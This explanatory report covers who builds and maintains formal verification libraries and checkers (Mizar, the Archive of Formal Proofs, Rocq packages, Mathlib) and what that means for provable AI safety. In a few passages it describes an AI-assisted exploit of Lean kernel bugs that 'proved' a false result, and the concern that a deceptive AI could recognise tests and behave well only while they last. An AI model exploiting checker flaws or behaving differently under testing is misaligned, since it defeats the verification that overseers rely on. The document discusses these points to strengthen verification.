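# Who builds and maintains large formal verification projects, and what that means for provable AI safety

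## What formal verification is and what provable AI safety needs from it

Formal verification uses machine-checked mathematics to prove that a system, such as a program, a chip or an aircraft's controller, meets its specification. A specification is a precise statement about the system's behaviour. Unlike testing, which tries a program on some inputs, a proof covers every input that the specification admits. People and, increasingly, AI systems write these proofs in proof assistants such as Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq), which are programs that check each step.

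Some researchers want to make AI safe in the same way, by requiring checkable proof that a system meets a safety specification. These provable-safety approaches depend on a lot of shared infrastructure that people have to build and maintain: programs that check proofs, libraries of formal mathematics, verified software, models of the physical world, and specifications that more than one party accepts.

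### A small proof and what it leaves out

Take a function that finds the values two lists have in common:

```
common(a, b):
    result = empty list
    for each x in a:
        if x is in b and x is not in result:
            add x to result
    return result
```

Its specification requires that no value occur twice in the result and that a value be in the result if and only if it is in both a and b.

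The proof uses an invariant, a statement that stays true each time round the loop. Here the invariant is that after k steps, the result contains, without repeats, exactly the values from the first k elements of a that also occur in b. At k = 0 this is true because the result is empty. If it is true after k elements, it is true after k + 1, since the loop adds the next element only when b contains it and the result does not. When the loop ends, k equals the length of a, so the invariant is the same statement as the specification. The author writes this argument in the formal language of a proof assistant, and the computer checks that every line follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule.

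The proof covers lists of any length. It doesn't cover how long the function takes, how much memory it needs, whether the compiler translates it faithfully for the processor, or whether it is the function the user wanted. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) discusses a specification for this task that GPT-4 wrote and expert reviewers labelled "strong". It required every value in the result to appear in both lists, but didn't require every value that appears in both lists to be in the result. A function that always returns an empty list satisfies that specification, and a proof assistant would correctly accept the proof. Even the repaired version involves a choice about duplicates, because a user who gives [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] may want [2,2] back. Lahiri points out that only the user can determine whether a specification is correct.

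The same pattern appears in a full-sized project, lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression library that ten AI agents wrote and proved in Lean. One of its main theorems is that, for any data under a gigabyte, decompressing the compressed data returns the original. Taken alone, this theorem would also hold for a program that copied its input unchanged. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that an AI agent attacked the code with about 105 million trials, using deliberately awkward inputs. The agent found no memory errors in the verified application code, but it found two bugs elsewhere. One was in the part that reads archive headers, which nobody had proved anything about. A 156-byte file with a false size in its header could crash it. The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code beneath every compiled Lean program. When the runtime was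 given an enormous size, an addition wrapped around to a small number, so it reserved far too little memory.

### What remains to trust

Proof assistants separate finding a proof from checking it. The proof can come from a person, a search program or an unreliable AI model, because it still has to pass the kernel, the small part of the proof assistant that checks every proof. The kernel itself has no such safeguard, so if a bug makes it accept invalid proofs, a clever or lucky finder can prove any statement, including a false one.

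In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about a simple arithmetic rule. Openwall (2026), a security site, recorded that both Lean's official kernel and an independent checker called nanoda had accepted it. The official kernel had skipped a check on one kind of definition. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), a malicious program could use this bug to prove False, from which every other statement follows. Nanoda had an unrelated bug, and the proof exploited both. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, commented, "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels." His team pushed a fix an hour after the report, according to the extracts from his postmortem in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, and an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the proof. A second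 checker therefore helps if someone keeps it current.

Flaws outside the kernel can mislead people too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a nonsensical argument with Lean's check marks beside it, caused by a bug in a string-slicing function. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in The Lean Language Reference, distinguishes honest proof attempts from malicious ones and groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with the malicious ones. For high-risk cases, it recommends writing the theorem statement in a trusted file, building the proof in a sandbox, and rechecking it with more than one kernel. Even then, the user has to trust that the logic is sound, the sandbox is secure, the checkers don't all share a bug, and the theorem statement means what it appears to mean.

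Verification also relies on physical assumptions. The seL4 microkernel, one of the best-known verified programs, is the core of an operating system (not a "kernel" in the proof-checker sense). When Klein and colleagues (2009) announced its proof, they assumed that the compiler, assembly code, boot code, cache management and hardware were correct. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proofs still assume that about 340 lines of ARM assembly and some 1,200 lines of boot code are correct, and that the hardware behaves as the formal model predicts. Devices that write to memory without going through the processor must be absent or well behaved. The confidentiality proof does not cover secrets that leak through timing. This list is unusually frank, and it leaves much less to trust than the whole program, but attackers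 can also use it to find what the proofs don't cover.

### The guaranteed safe AI framework

The best-known provable-safety approach comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper with seventeen authors, among them Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They define a guaranteed safe AI system as one that carries a quantitative safety guarantee, which three components produce together:

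- a world model, a formal description of the environment from which one can derive the consequences of the system's actions;
- a safety specification, a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which supplies a proof certificate, or a bound on the probability of failure, for the system relative to the world model.

The probabilistic form of the guarantee is roughly that, under every world model in a stated set, the probability that the system violates the specification is at most p. Using a set of models allows for uncertainty that nobody can assign a probability to. One of the paper's examples is a machine that screens orders for synthetic DNA. The world model relates molecular structure to disease, the specification requires rejecting sequences that could help make a pathogen, and the AI system must verify that the risk from each sequence stays below a conservative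 bound.

The paper grades each component on a scale. World models range from none at all, through trained black-box simulators and models fully audited by human experts, to formally verified abstractions of physical law. Specifications range from the intuitions of a panel of judges to a complete encoding of everything people might want. Verifiers have eleven levels, with ad-hoc testing near the bottom and human-readable proofs at the top, and only the top three give strong guarantees. Dalrymple and colleagues think humans don't need to understand the system or its proof, because a few hundred lines of human-written code can check the proof. The Lean episode suggests that even small checkers need scrutiny.

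They argue against relying on tests because tests only sample a system's behaviour. Red-teamers can miss a failure, the world can drift away from the test conditions, and a deceptive system may recognise the test and behave well while it lasts. A proof doesn't miss failures the way red-teamers can, but it relies on a world model, which can also differ from reality. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, as a footnote in the paper assumes, a policy that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at one in a thousand and a thousand steps, that lower bound is about 37%. They consider it a merit that the assumption is explicit, but the objection that world models are the real bottleneck starts from this same dependence on the model.

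The case for formal verification is also economic. Developers must pay for thorough safety evaluations again with each new AI system, which tempts them to cut corners. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that good specifications and scalable verification methods, once they exist, would serve many later systems at a much lower marginal cost. The savings depend on components that many developers share, and last only as long as somebody maintains them.

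### Five kinds of shared infrastructure

Trusted checkers (a) are the most mature item. In late November 2026 the Lean Kernel Arena, a public test bench, listed 36 checkers for Lean proofs, some of them variants of one another. The official kernel gave the right answer on all 97 invalid and 150 valid test proofs, and rechecked Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, in about 34 minutes of computing time. Checkers can also be proved correct themselves. Carneiro (2026), in *Lean4Lean*, has done this for parts of Lean's kernel and found a soundness bug in the process. AI agents now build checkers too. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes verified ones for the output of automatic logic solvers, including one as fast as its fastest unverified rival. Checkers are small programs, but they take expertise to build and a continuing effort to find ways to break them.

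Mathematical libraries (b) let projects reuse existing proofs in calculus and probability instead of writing their own. Several proof assistants have large libraries, and *Growing Mathlib* (2025) puts the Archive of Formal Proofs, the collection for Isabelle, at 4.8 million lines. Writing a new entry is recognisably mathematics, but keeping millions of lines consistent is closer to maintaining a software company's codebase. Maintainers review contributions, choose common definitions, and repair proofs when a definition or the proof assistant changes.

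Verified operating systems, compilers and cryptography (c) matter because an AI system, or the software meant to confine it, runs on a computer that somebody can attack. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes modest early targets, such as machines that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds access controls and isolation for AI agents. Good components already exist, including seL4, the C compiler CompCert and the cryptographic library HACL*. Expert teams took years to build the field's landmark projects. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), one person with AI tools develops a stack from application to chip design in five weeks, with the degree of verification stated for each layer. That greatly reduces the effort needed for a first version. Users still need drivers, support for new processors, security fixes, and proofs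 that are updated as the code changes.

Models of hardware and physical systems (d) are much patchier. Engineers have long modelled aircraft controllers, and scientists have simulators for epidemics and particle physics. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the thesis of a British government programme on AI safety, lists many modelling languages, from differential equations to Petri nets, and aims to find a common foundation for combining them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also includes world models with formal guarantees as a research subject. This work requires measurement as well as mathematics, since no proof assistant can confirm that a formula describes a real power grid or human cell.

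Agreed specifications (e) exist where the goal is narrow: a robot does not collide, a controller keeps a machine within a safe region, a new program computes the same function as the old one. No comparable specification exists for "the system causes no harm." Writing one would also mean deciding how much risk is acceptable and to whom. Dalrymple and colleagues want collective deliberation to settle that, and Ammann asks how the choices could be legitimate in the eyes of the people they affect. This work looks more like standards-setting than programming, and making proofs easier to produce does not remove the need for it. If anything, it makes the work more important, since according to Ammann, trust concentrates in the specifications and their surrounding assumptions as proof search scales up.

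### Why such things go short of money

Most items in this inventory are public goods. Once a proof library or checker is freely available, anyone, including companies that paid nothing towards it, can use it without leaving less for others. Each potential funder can therefore wait for someone else to pay. Issues in Science and Technology's *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward* observes that venture capital and industry have little incentive to make broadly accessible research tools. Academic institutions generally lack the engineering teams to build them, and the Federation of American Scientists adds that academic incentives disfavour larger team projects with a low chance of publishable results. Adapting an operating system proof to a new processor, for example, usually doesn't bring the acclaim that the first proof did.

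Upkeep makes this worse because it has no natural end. A verified artifact (a proof library, or a program together with its proof) depends on a proof assistant and often on other libraries, and a change in any of them can break it. The proof assistant Lean went from stable release 4.32.2 in late July 2026 to 4.35.0 by late November. *Growing Mathlib* found relatively little written on tools and practices for maintaining large libraries, despite their growth.

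AI may reduce the work of repairing projects, but it also makes them easier to start, which increases the number that need repair. New projects that are built quickly also still depend on older ones. The five-week stack in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* started from empty repositories but was built on Mathlib, which other people maintain.

### Four questions to ask of any project

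The first is cost, meaning the money and person-years (one person working full time for one year) spent to produce a usable version. This has to be counted separately from later maintenance, because a project that took little money and work to finish can still take a lot to maintain.

Maintenance is the work of keeping an artifact correct, compiling and usable as its tools, code and users' needs change. The question is who does that work, who pays for it, and who has the authority to accept or refuse changes. The people with that authority are the maintainers, and a library with hundreds of contributors may have very few of them.

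Contributor incentives are the reasons people take part: a salary, a doctorate, a publication, a product that needs the code, or enjoyment. They help predict which jobs get done. People motivated by publications will tend to leave documentation and repairs to someone else, and a company may fix only the parts it ships.

Handover is the transfer of responsibility when the first team or funder leaves. It succeeds if, five years after the grant ends, someone can still rebuild the artifact, understands its proofs well enough to change them, and has the authority to publish the result.

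## Mizar, the Archive of Formal Proofs and Rocq packages: libraries kept by academics

A proof that a computer accepted ten years ago may fail today, even though the theorem is still true. Martens, Tosch and colleagues (2026) found in *Is truth futureproof?* that several proofs from five to ten years ago no longer ran without repairs. By then the author has often finished a doctorate or changed jobs, so someone else has to do the repair. The archives that computer science conferences use don't help, because reviewers run the proof once, around the time the paper comes out, and the archive then stores the files unchanged.

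Academics have tried several ways of maintaining proof libraries. A committee revises the central library of the Mizar proof assistant. Isabelle's developers repair other people's proofs whenever they change Isabelle. Rocq users mostly leave each package to its author, and volunteers adopt some of the packages that authors abandon.

### Mizar: a committee revises everything

Andrzej Trybulec first presented the ideas behind Mizar at a Warsaw seminar in November 1973, according to the Mizar home page. Paulson's *Mizar* (2026) describes it as one of the earliest and most influential proof assistants for mathematics, designed from the start to accept something close to ordinary mathematical writing. After about fifteen years of experimental versions, the project settled on building the Mizar Mathematical Library. Two of the library's articles provide the foundations, and Mizar checks that everything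 else follows from them.

In May 2025 the Mizar library reached version 5.94.1493. The last number is by convention the number of articles, so the library has grown by roughly 40 articles a year since the late 1980s. In *Size of Mizar/MML*, a user counted 75,571 theorems in the library. At 3.7 million lines it is smaller than Isabelle's archive, but *Growing Mathlib* suggests that it may contain more mathematics, because about half of the Isabelle articles analyse or verify algorithms.

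Contributors are rewarded with a publication, because the journal *Formalized Mathematics* prints accepted articles in English generated automatically from the formal text. The library's copy can still change after publication. Before 2006 a small Library Committee made most of the improvements, which was quick, but authors kept repeating the same mistakes. Mizar then made review mandatory, and the committee still revises articles that reviewers rate highly. It also has software that looks for duplicate lemmas.

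This arrangement gives a few people the authority to tidy the whole library. It also ties the library to the University of Białystok, where Trybulec worked and where it is still mainly based. Its funding is mostly academic salaries there. Bancerek and colleagues (2018), in an overview written largely from Białystok, describe uses beyond publication, including teaching and supplying training data for automated provers.

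### The Archive of Formal Proofs: publication with repairs included

Tobias Nipkow and Gerwin Klein founded the Archive of Formal Proofs for Isabelle in 2004. Each entry has its own authors, who choose their own definitions and may build on other entries. The archive's *Statistics* page lists 1,024 entries by 607 authors, with about 5.42 million lines. In *The Archive of Formal Proofs* (2025), Eberl reported an earlier count of 929 entries by 566 authors. Growth has sped up, from one million lines in the first eleven years to more than four million in the next eleven.

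The Archive of Formal Proofs looks a lot like a journal. It has an ISSN, the computer science index dblp covers it, and editors referee submissions. Its *About* page names eight editors and lists "a central, citable place for authors" to publish among the archive's aims. Eberl, one of the eight, more modestly compares it to a data repository. One editor usually reviews a submission alone, which takes from a few days to several weeks. Submissions need not be particularly novel, and the editors lack the time and expertise to guarantee that an entry formalises what its author says it does.

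Diekmann (2017) warns in *Provably Secure Networks*, a thesis on network configuration, that acceptance into the Archive of Formal Proofs guarantees that the proofs are sound but not that the results are useful. Diekmann published there anyway, because the community keeps accepted entries working with later versions of Isabelle. For a doctoral student about to leave the field, having others maintain the proofs may matter as much as the citation.

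On paper, the author is responsible for it. The Archive of Formal Proofs' *Entry Submission* guidelines require authors to maintain their entry or nominate someone who will, and warn that Isabelle's developers can assist but lack the resources to maintain the whole archive. Eberl thinks it unrealistic to expect authors to keep up indefinitely, and *Reliably Reproducing Machine-Checked Proofs with the Coq Platform* (2022) confirms that Isabelle developers do most of the updating. In practice, a change to Isabelle reaches an entry like this:

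1. A developer changes Isabelle or its basic library and rebuilds the main libraries first. This took 7.5 or 12 minutes when Wenzel (2019), in *Isabelle technology for the Archive of Formal Proofs with application to MMT*, described the routine.
2. Servers in Munich rebuild the archive, apart from its slowest entries, to see what the change has broken. By 2024 a full run often took one to two hours. A newer system spreads the work over eight machines and needs about 45 minutes.
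3. If an entry fails, whoever made the change repairs it, usually within a week or two. Eberl's rule is "If you break it, you have to fix it." The entry's author need not be involved.
4. Some weeks before an Isabelle release, Klein splits off a copy of the archive to go with it. In 2023, for example, Klein (2023) gave authors until 20 August to get their improvements in.
5. A few days after the Isabelle release, Klein publishes the matching archive. Editors can still add new entries to it, but the existing proofs stay frozen until the next release, about nine months later. Readers can also still get the older versions.

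An apparently harmless change to a prover can break a proof. Luan, Sanan and colleagues, in *Why the Proof Fails in Different Versions of Theorem Provers*, trace one such failure to Isabelle2021-1, whose developers added facts about the maximum of two numbers to the rules that Isabelle applies automatically when simplifying a formula. In one archive entry, an automatic proof step applied the new rules, simplified its goal in an unhelpful direction and got stuck, even though the theorem was still true and the author's text had not changed. Finding the cause meant identifying the responsible rule among several thousand.

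Isabelle's developers also learn what their users depend on by testing every change against the archive. *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* (2019) calls this a reality check but acknowledges that the upkeep is a burden. Eberl points out another drawback: any small change can break many entries, which may discourage developers from improving Isabelle at all.

### How much upkeep old proofs need

Luan and colleagues have the best measurements. They took the archive as it stood at three past releases and ran it on later versions of Isabelle, skipping over each failed proof so that they could find the next failure. Across all the combinations they collected 12,079 distinct problems. Moving the archive forward by a single release gave these results:

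| Upgrade | Lines in the older archive | Problems | Lines per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 to 2021-1 | 3,222,535 | 3,007 | about 1,070 |
| 2021-1 to 2022 | 3,602,415 | 2,116 | about 1,700 |
| 2022 to 2023 | 3,945,286 | 1,886 | about 2,090 |

So an entry of average size, about 6,000 lines, would need roughly three to six repairs per release. Many would be easy, because 3,596 of the 6,562 problems whose cause a program could trace automatically came from renaming or moving something, and the repair is to put in the new name. The hard cases are more like the maximum example. Luan and colleagues count problems rather than hours, so their figures can't be turned into person-years or a budget.

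An older, rougher figure covers all edits, including improvements. Nipkow (2017), in *AFP statistics*, estimated that half the lines in an entry get modified over time, though he couldn't remember exactly what the measurement covered. Paulson (2017), in *AFP statistics*, considered this something to be proud of, since in some rival systems people add new proofs and almost never change old ones.

The amount of maintenance work also varies widely between upgrades. In *Lean Pool* (2026), an archive of Lean projects that AI agents repair, 100 of 143 projects failed to compile at one upgrade, followed by 19 of 145, 3 of 148 and 97 of 191 at the next three. A budget based on the third upgrade would have been far too small for the fourth.

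Proofs outside the archive don't get this service and, according to Eberl, soon stop working unless a company or a large research group looks after them. His example is Jeremy Avigad's formalisation of the prime number theorem, a landmark result about how often primes occur.

### Rocq: owners, orphans and volunteers

Rocq has no equivalent of the Archive of Formal Proofs. Authors maintain their own packages and can list them in an index for opam, a program that downloads packages and their dependencies. The people who run the index do only minimal reviewing and updating. Rocq's developers normally repair outside packages only if they are in the test suite used to check changes to Rocq. The Coq Platform, a curated collection, offers generally useful packages for several versions of Rocq but leaves out most research proofs.

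This makes the total hard to count. Eberl believes Rocq's packages together are much larger than the Isabelle archive. The best-known library, Mathematical Components, has only about 150,000 lines. Growth may have slowed around the time of the pandemic. A participant in the forum thread *Visualizing contributions to the Coq implementation and all Coq opam packages* felt then that contributions had been levelling off for a year or two. According to the thread, many people may also write Rocq code for a paper and never add it to the index.

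A package can end up unmaintained when its owner loses interest. *A grounded theory of Community Package Maintenance Organizations* (2021) notes that this risk is greatest for packages that depend on very few people, and studies groups that adopt such packages in several programming languages. Rocq's group is the volunteer-run coq-community, now called rocq-community. It will host a package if the author has stopped maintaining it and someone else volunteers, if several people already work on it together, or if an active author wants more help.

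An adoption starts with a public request on GitHub, the code-hosting site. The request for the editor CoqIDE, *Proposal to move CoqIDE to Coq-community*, lists the original authors, the licence, the current location and the state of the code, and is labelled "move-project" and "maintainer-wanted". The organisers then advertise on the Rocq forum, and volunteers reply with a few lines on their motivation and experience. *Call for volunteer maintainers of CoqIDE* also invited them to outline their plans and say how long they expected to stay, though this was not a binding commitment. Rocq's core team and coq-community's owners choose from the volunteers. The work is unpaid, though *Volunteer interim maintainers needed for VsCoq* offered credit in Rocq's release notes.

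CORN is a library of constructive mathematics that began at the University of Nijmegen. Coq-community and Rocq's own developers have largely maintained it and a related library, math-classes, for years. Coq-community later published *Call for volunteer maintainers of math-classes and CORN*, seeking more people to keep both libraries compatible with Rocq and publish a release at most every six months. It expected this to be "a very limited amount of work."

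The workload is small partly because both libraries are in Rocq's test suite, so the core developers help fix what they break. Isabelle has the same arrangement, but Rocq's covers only a selection of packages. A package outside the suite needs a volunteer with more time, and some never get one. *Listing and preserving formalized mathematical results in Coq* introduced a list of mathematical results that don't run on the current version and have no maintainer, and warned that people may formalise the same mathematics again.

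### Do separate entries scale better and combine worse?

*Experiences from Exporting Major Proof Assistant Libraries* (2020) argues that Isabelle has too many users for a single integrated library like Lean's Mathlib. Accepting separate entries does seem to scale well. Eight editors run the Archive of Formal Proofs, which recently gained around a hundred entries in a year, and they can do this because they don't have to agree with each author on definitions, such as that of a polynomial. Mizar, which is centrally curated, has averaged about 40 articles a year, but Isabelle also has more users, so the difference may have little to do with how the libraries are run.

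Repairing proofs scales less well, because each new entry gives Isabelle's developers more to rebuild and fix. Only about fifteen people actively maintain Isabelle itself. Faster build servers have helped so far, and so has proof automation, which lets developers repair proofs they don't understand.

The complaint about duplication is justified. Almost everyone who formalises something finds a basic fact missing from the library and proves it in their own entry, often with a note that it belongs elsewhere. Few people have the authority to move it into Isabelle's main library, and Paulson is the main one who regularly does. Later authors either import an unrelated entry for the fact or copy it. Eberl describes material on multivariate polynomials scattered over half a dozen entries that import one another and are about something else, a mess that is "not bad enough for anyone to actually clean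 up." The archive's rules add to the duplication. Authors may add to an entry but should not change it in ways that affect others, so a better definition usually has to go into a new entry alongside the old one.

It is less clear whether separate entries combine badly. Most entries are not used by any other, and the most reused one, a small library about positions in lists, is used by just 26. But many entries are the end of a piece of research, and nobody would expect to build on them. At least all the entries in a release work with the same version of Isabelle, so a user can try to combine any two. Eberl reports that Rocq's packages as a whole are neither compatible with one another nor free of duplication. He is not a neutral source, but the Rocq developers wouldn't need the Coq Platform if packages stayed compatible without it. Packages therefore seem hard to combine mainly because they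 are allowed to drift onto different versions, which central repair prevents. Removing duplication also takes a person with the time and authority to reorganise other people's work, and Mizar's committee is the only one of these arrangements that provides that.

A safety proof may have to combine probability, differential equations and the behaviour of programs. An author who finds three different versions of a definition has to prove that they are equivalent before starting the safety proof.

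### When the professors retire

Seven of the eight editors of the Archive of Formal Proofs have a university post or affiliation, and the build servers belong to Nipkow's group at the Technical University of Munich. Nobody had to raise money specifically for the archive, because professors, postdocs and students maintained it as part of their jobs. This arrangement worked for twenty years, until Nipkow and Paulson both retired.

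In *An Isabelle Foundation?*, Paulson (2025) told the other developers in January 2025 that Munich was withdrawing its resources, and that he had even heard suggestions that Isabelle might not survive much longer. He proposed a foundation to collect money from industry, which Amazon, a company that relies on Isabelle internally, had been pushing for. Some developers objected to working through the Linux Foundation, an established host for such projects, because they feared it would dictate how they dealt with users. One did not want money for military work. Paulson replied that the only sanction the Linux Foundation could impose was to end its involvement, and that the project could exclude certain sectors.

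A foundation would not replace the students and postdocs whom Munich and Cambridge had steadily supplied, many of whom became key developers. Paulson therefore also asked for a new host university and an academic there who would bring in doctoral students. Later in 2025, Eberl still did not know who would host, maintain and pay for the infrastructure. Nipkow's group was about to close, and Makarius Wenzel, Isabelle's main engineer, had no institution supporting him. When Huch's dissertation on scaling the archive, *Big Math in Interactive Theorem Provers* (2026), was published, the university's record did not name the holder of the Munich chair.

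Even so, the releases have continued. On 5 October 2026 Makarius Wenzel (2026) published the third release candidate of Isabelle2026, with a matching version of the archive.

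## Mathlib: a volunteer library and its paid support team

Isabelle users who need a definition may find several competing versions in the Archive of Formal Proofs. Lean's Mathlib avoids most of this by having hundreds of people build a single library on one set of definitions. This requires someone to check that every addition fits with the rest. For Mathlib's first eight years, academics did most of this checking in time left over from their jobs. Since September 2025 a small paid team has helped them.

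### How Mathlib grew, and why it is one library

Leonardo de Moura began developing Lean in 2013. In the summer of 2017, Lean's developers moved much of its core library into a separate repository, which became Mathlib. Mario Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl, then at Carnegie Mellon University, led the project at first. Mathlib grew from about 15,000 lines to 140,000 in two years. In *2 million*, van Doorn (2025) announced that it had reached two million lines on 28 October 2025, though Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, replied that he had heard more than 300,000 of them were blank.

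*Introduction to Mathlib* (Rothgang, 2026) gives 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions for August 2026, which is 24% and 16% more than in Rothgang's October 2025 slides, which are also called *Growing Mathlib*. If the number of lines grew at similar rates, Mathlib had roughly 2.3 to 2.5 million lines by August 2026.

Rocq and Isabelle already had large libraries in 2017, so it isn't obvious why mathematicians needed mathlib. In slides from October, Rothgang attributes its success to documentation that mathematicians could understand, to a design aimed at research mathematics, and partly to being in the right place at the right time.

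The argument for a single library is that any part of mathematics may turn out to be useful in combination with any other, so the parts must be compatible. Mathlib's contributors therefore state definitions and theorems as generally as they can. For example, Mathlib treats vector spaces as a special case of modules, which allow a wider range of multipliers, instead of defining them separately. Every theorem about modules then applies to vector spaces too. According to Rothgang, Mathlib's definition of a manifold is more general than any textbook's. This generality saves a lot of duplicate work, but a newcomer who searches for the textbook version may not recognise what they find.

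A change to a basic definition can break proofs anywhere in Mathlib, and the person making the change has to repair them all before the maintainers will accept it.

### One contribution, from proposal to approval

In the summer of 2025, a contributor submitted a pull request to add free monads to Mathlib. A free monad is a construction from functional programming that represents a computation as data. A pull request is a proposed change that others can inspect and discuss on GitHub before it becomes part of the library. This one contained 696 lines in five files.

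Since June 2025, contributors have had to prepare pull requests in their own copies of Mathlib. *New contribution model* (Commelin, 2025) announced the change, which removed ordinary contributors' right to write to the main repository and left them only the right to label pull requests. Contributors must also disclose any use of AI.

Next, servers build the library with the change included and confirm that the new proofs have no gaps and don't rely on extra axioms. Other programs check the style and look for common mistakes. A script then posts a summary of which theorems the author has renamed, which files now depend on which others, and whether the change adds to the library's backlog of untidy code. Another script labels the pull request by subject and picks a reviewer at random from those with the right expertise and time to spare.

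Lean has already checked the proofs, so reviewers mostly look at whether the definitions are right, the theorems are general enough and the new material is in the right place. Anyone may review. Appointed reviewers can recommend a pull request by commenting "maintainer merge", which notifies the maintainers. A maintainer then makes the final decision. If the maintainer approves, a program called bors tests the change together with the current library and merges it only if everything still works.

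The free monad contribution had gone most of the way through this process, with 146 comments, two approvals and a recommendation to the maintainers. Yet a screenshot in *Growing Mathlib* shows it unassigned on a list of stale pull requests. It had been in review for 66 days, not counting time spent waiting for the author.

### Who has the authority

Maintainers serve two-year terms, which the community expects to renew unless someone becomes inactive or wants to stop, according to the Lean community's *Mathlib maintainers*. Existing maintainers invite new ones. An admin team oversees the wider organisation and decides how to resolve disputes. Members of all the community's teams elect it every year, with one vote each, as the Lean community's *Admin team* explains. Rothgang adds that the maintainers hold almost all technical discussions in public and avoid majority votes when they can reach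 a consensus.

The system dates from a reorganisation in September 2022, when pull requests had been piling up. *mathlib organization* (Commelin, 2022) reported that 25 maintainers were then responsible for everything: reviewing, passwords, the website, moderating the chat and talking about funding, all in one private channel. Appointing another maintainer was a big decision because it gave someone all of these powers. Pull requests also got stuck because others stayed away once someone had commented a few times and seemed to have claimed the review.

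The reorganisation split the jobs among teams and created the reviewers. Commelin expected this group to grow faster than the maintainers, and it did:

| | September 2022 | October 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributors | not given | 650 | 770 |
| Reviewers who are not maintainers | 9 | 27 | 32 |
| Maintainers | 25 | 26 | 28 |

About a third of merged pull requests now have a reviewer's recommendation before a maintainer looks at them. This saves the maintainers a good deal of work, but every change still needs a maintainer. *Growing Mathlib* describes the number of maintainers as growing steadily, to around 30, but these counts show a net gain of three in four years, while the library roughly doubled.

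### Keeping two million lines working

Mathlib's contributors constantly rename, generalise and move things, so code written for one version may fail on the next. When they rename a theorem, the old name still works for several months, with a warning that gives the new one. They handle renamed files differently because Lean reads the list of imported files before it can display any warning. They keep the old file for a while to direct users to the new one. These measures deal with the most common kind of breakage, at least if Lean resembles Isabelle, where Luan and colleagues found that renaming and moving caused over half of the failures they could trace.

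Linters catch other problems early. A linter is a program that looks for code that is valid but likely to cause trouble. In August 2025 Mathlib used 36 that check each command as the author writes it and 17 that inspect the finished library. One of them deals with the kind of failure that broke the Isabelle proof about maximums:

- The tactic `simp` simplifies a formula with whatever rules it has. (A tactic is a command that carries out a step of a proof.)
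- The tactic `rw` rewrites one particular expression, and fails if that expression isn't there.
- If an author uses `simp` and then `rw`, the proof may work today. Later somebody teaches `simp` a new rule, it simplifies further than before, and the expression that `rw` needs has disappeared.

The linter warns against following `simp` with `rw` on the same formula, so the author can write a sturdier proof from the start. Another linter, still a prototype, flags subtractions of natural numbers unless the author has assumed something that makes them safe. Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 for natural numbers, because none of them are negative, and an author who forgets this can prove a different theorem from the one they intended. Projects that depend on Mathlib can also use all of its linters.

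Some untidy code, which programmers call technical debt, gets in anyway, usually because a contributor needed a quick workaround. Every week a script counts the known workarounds and posts the total, and the change since the previous week, in the community's chat. *Growing Mathlib* acknowledges that this leads people to concentrate on whatever the script counts. The community therefore also keeps a list of jobs that are harder to measure, such as writing down unwritten policies and reorganising old directories.

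Maintainers also have to keep build times down, since each change means rechecking part of the library. Lean spends much of that time working out what sort of structure it is dealing with, for instance that the integers form a ring. Mathlib used to have combined categories for structures with both an algebra and an ordering. With m kinds of algebra and n kinds of ordering, Lean can have m × n combinations to search, compared with roughly m + n if the two are kept separate. When Yuyang Zhao separated them, this search took 20% less time and the whole build became 6% faster. Anne Baanen made a similar change to how Mathlib organises functions, which reduced the number of instructions in a build by 19%.

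New hardware helped even more. In *Mathlib Announcements*, a thread that van Doorn started in 2025, Joscha Mennicken reported in January 2026 that a full benchmark run took 14 minutes on a new machine, down from 25.5. Unlike a faster server, the code changes also help contributors with old laptops.

### The port to Lean 4

Mathlib went through a much larger upheaval between 2021 and 2023. Lean 4 was effectively a new language and could not run Lean 3 code, so the community had to either translate the whole library or stay on a version that Lean's developers were phasing out.

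Carneiro wrote a program called mathport that translated as much as it could, and a small group rebuilt the common tactics by hand. In October and November 2022 the effort opened to the wider community, whose members corrected mathport's output for the mathematical files. They ported about a million lines in ten months, roughly a dozen files a day, and finished by the summer of 2023.

They managed this partly by putting off the difficult parts. Where a faithful translation wasn't possible, they used a workaround and left a "porting note" to explain it. The ported library contained well over 5,000 of these notes. Pietro Monticone classified them in early 2024. A year later, Baanen, Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin dealt with more than two thirds of them in three months, partly because improvements to Lean had made many obsolete. About 1,500 remained in August 2025, two years after the port.

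All three have worked for the Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean. So the wider community did the port, which had a clear end point, and people employed in the field did much of the cleanup. *Growing Mathlib* doesn't estimate the hours either took, and says the port still deserves a proper account. An estimate would help anyone budgeting for a similar move, because the port may be the largest mostly manual migration of formal mathematics so far.

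Mathlib's maintainers now adapt it to new versions of Lean in smaller steps. Lean has a release every month, and a separate branch of Mathlib follows the nightly test versions so that problems show up before the release. If a fix is awkward, the maintainers leave a note, as they did in the port. If there is no simple fix, they can sometimes switch the old behaviour back on to give themselves more time. Lean's developers also find out which of their changes require ugly workarounds in Mathlib.

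### Why people do it unpaid

One reason Rothgang gives is that formalising mathematics is fun, like programming or a video game. It also lets people work with strangers without having to trust their proofs, because Lean checks them. Twenty-eight people, many of them undergraduates or from other fields, contributed to a formal proof of Carleson's theorem, a hard result about when Fourier series converge. The proof took 35,000 to 40,000 lines. Undergraduates can help prove such a theorem because a well-planned formal proof has many small pieces to hand out.

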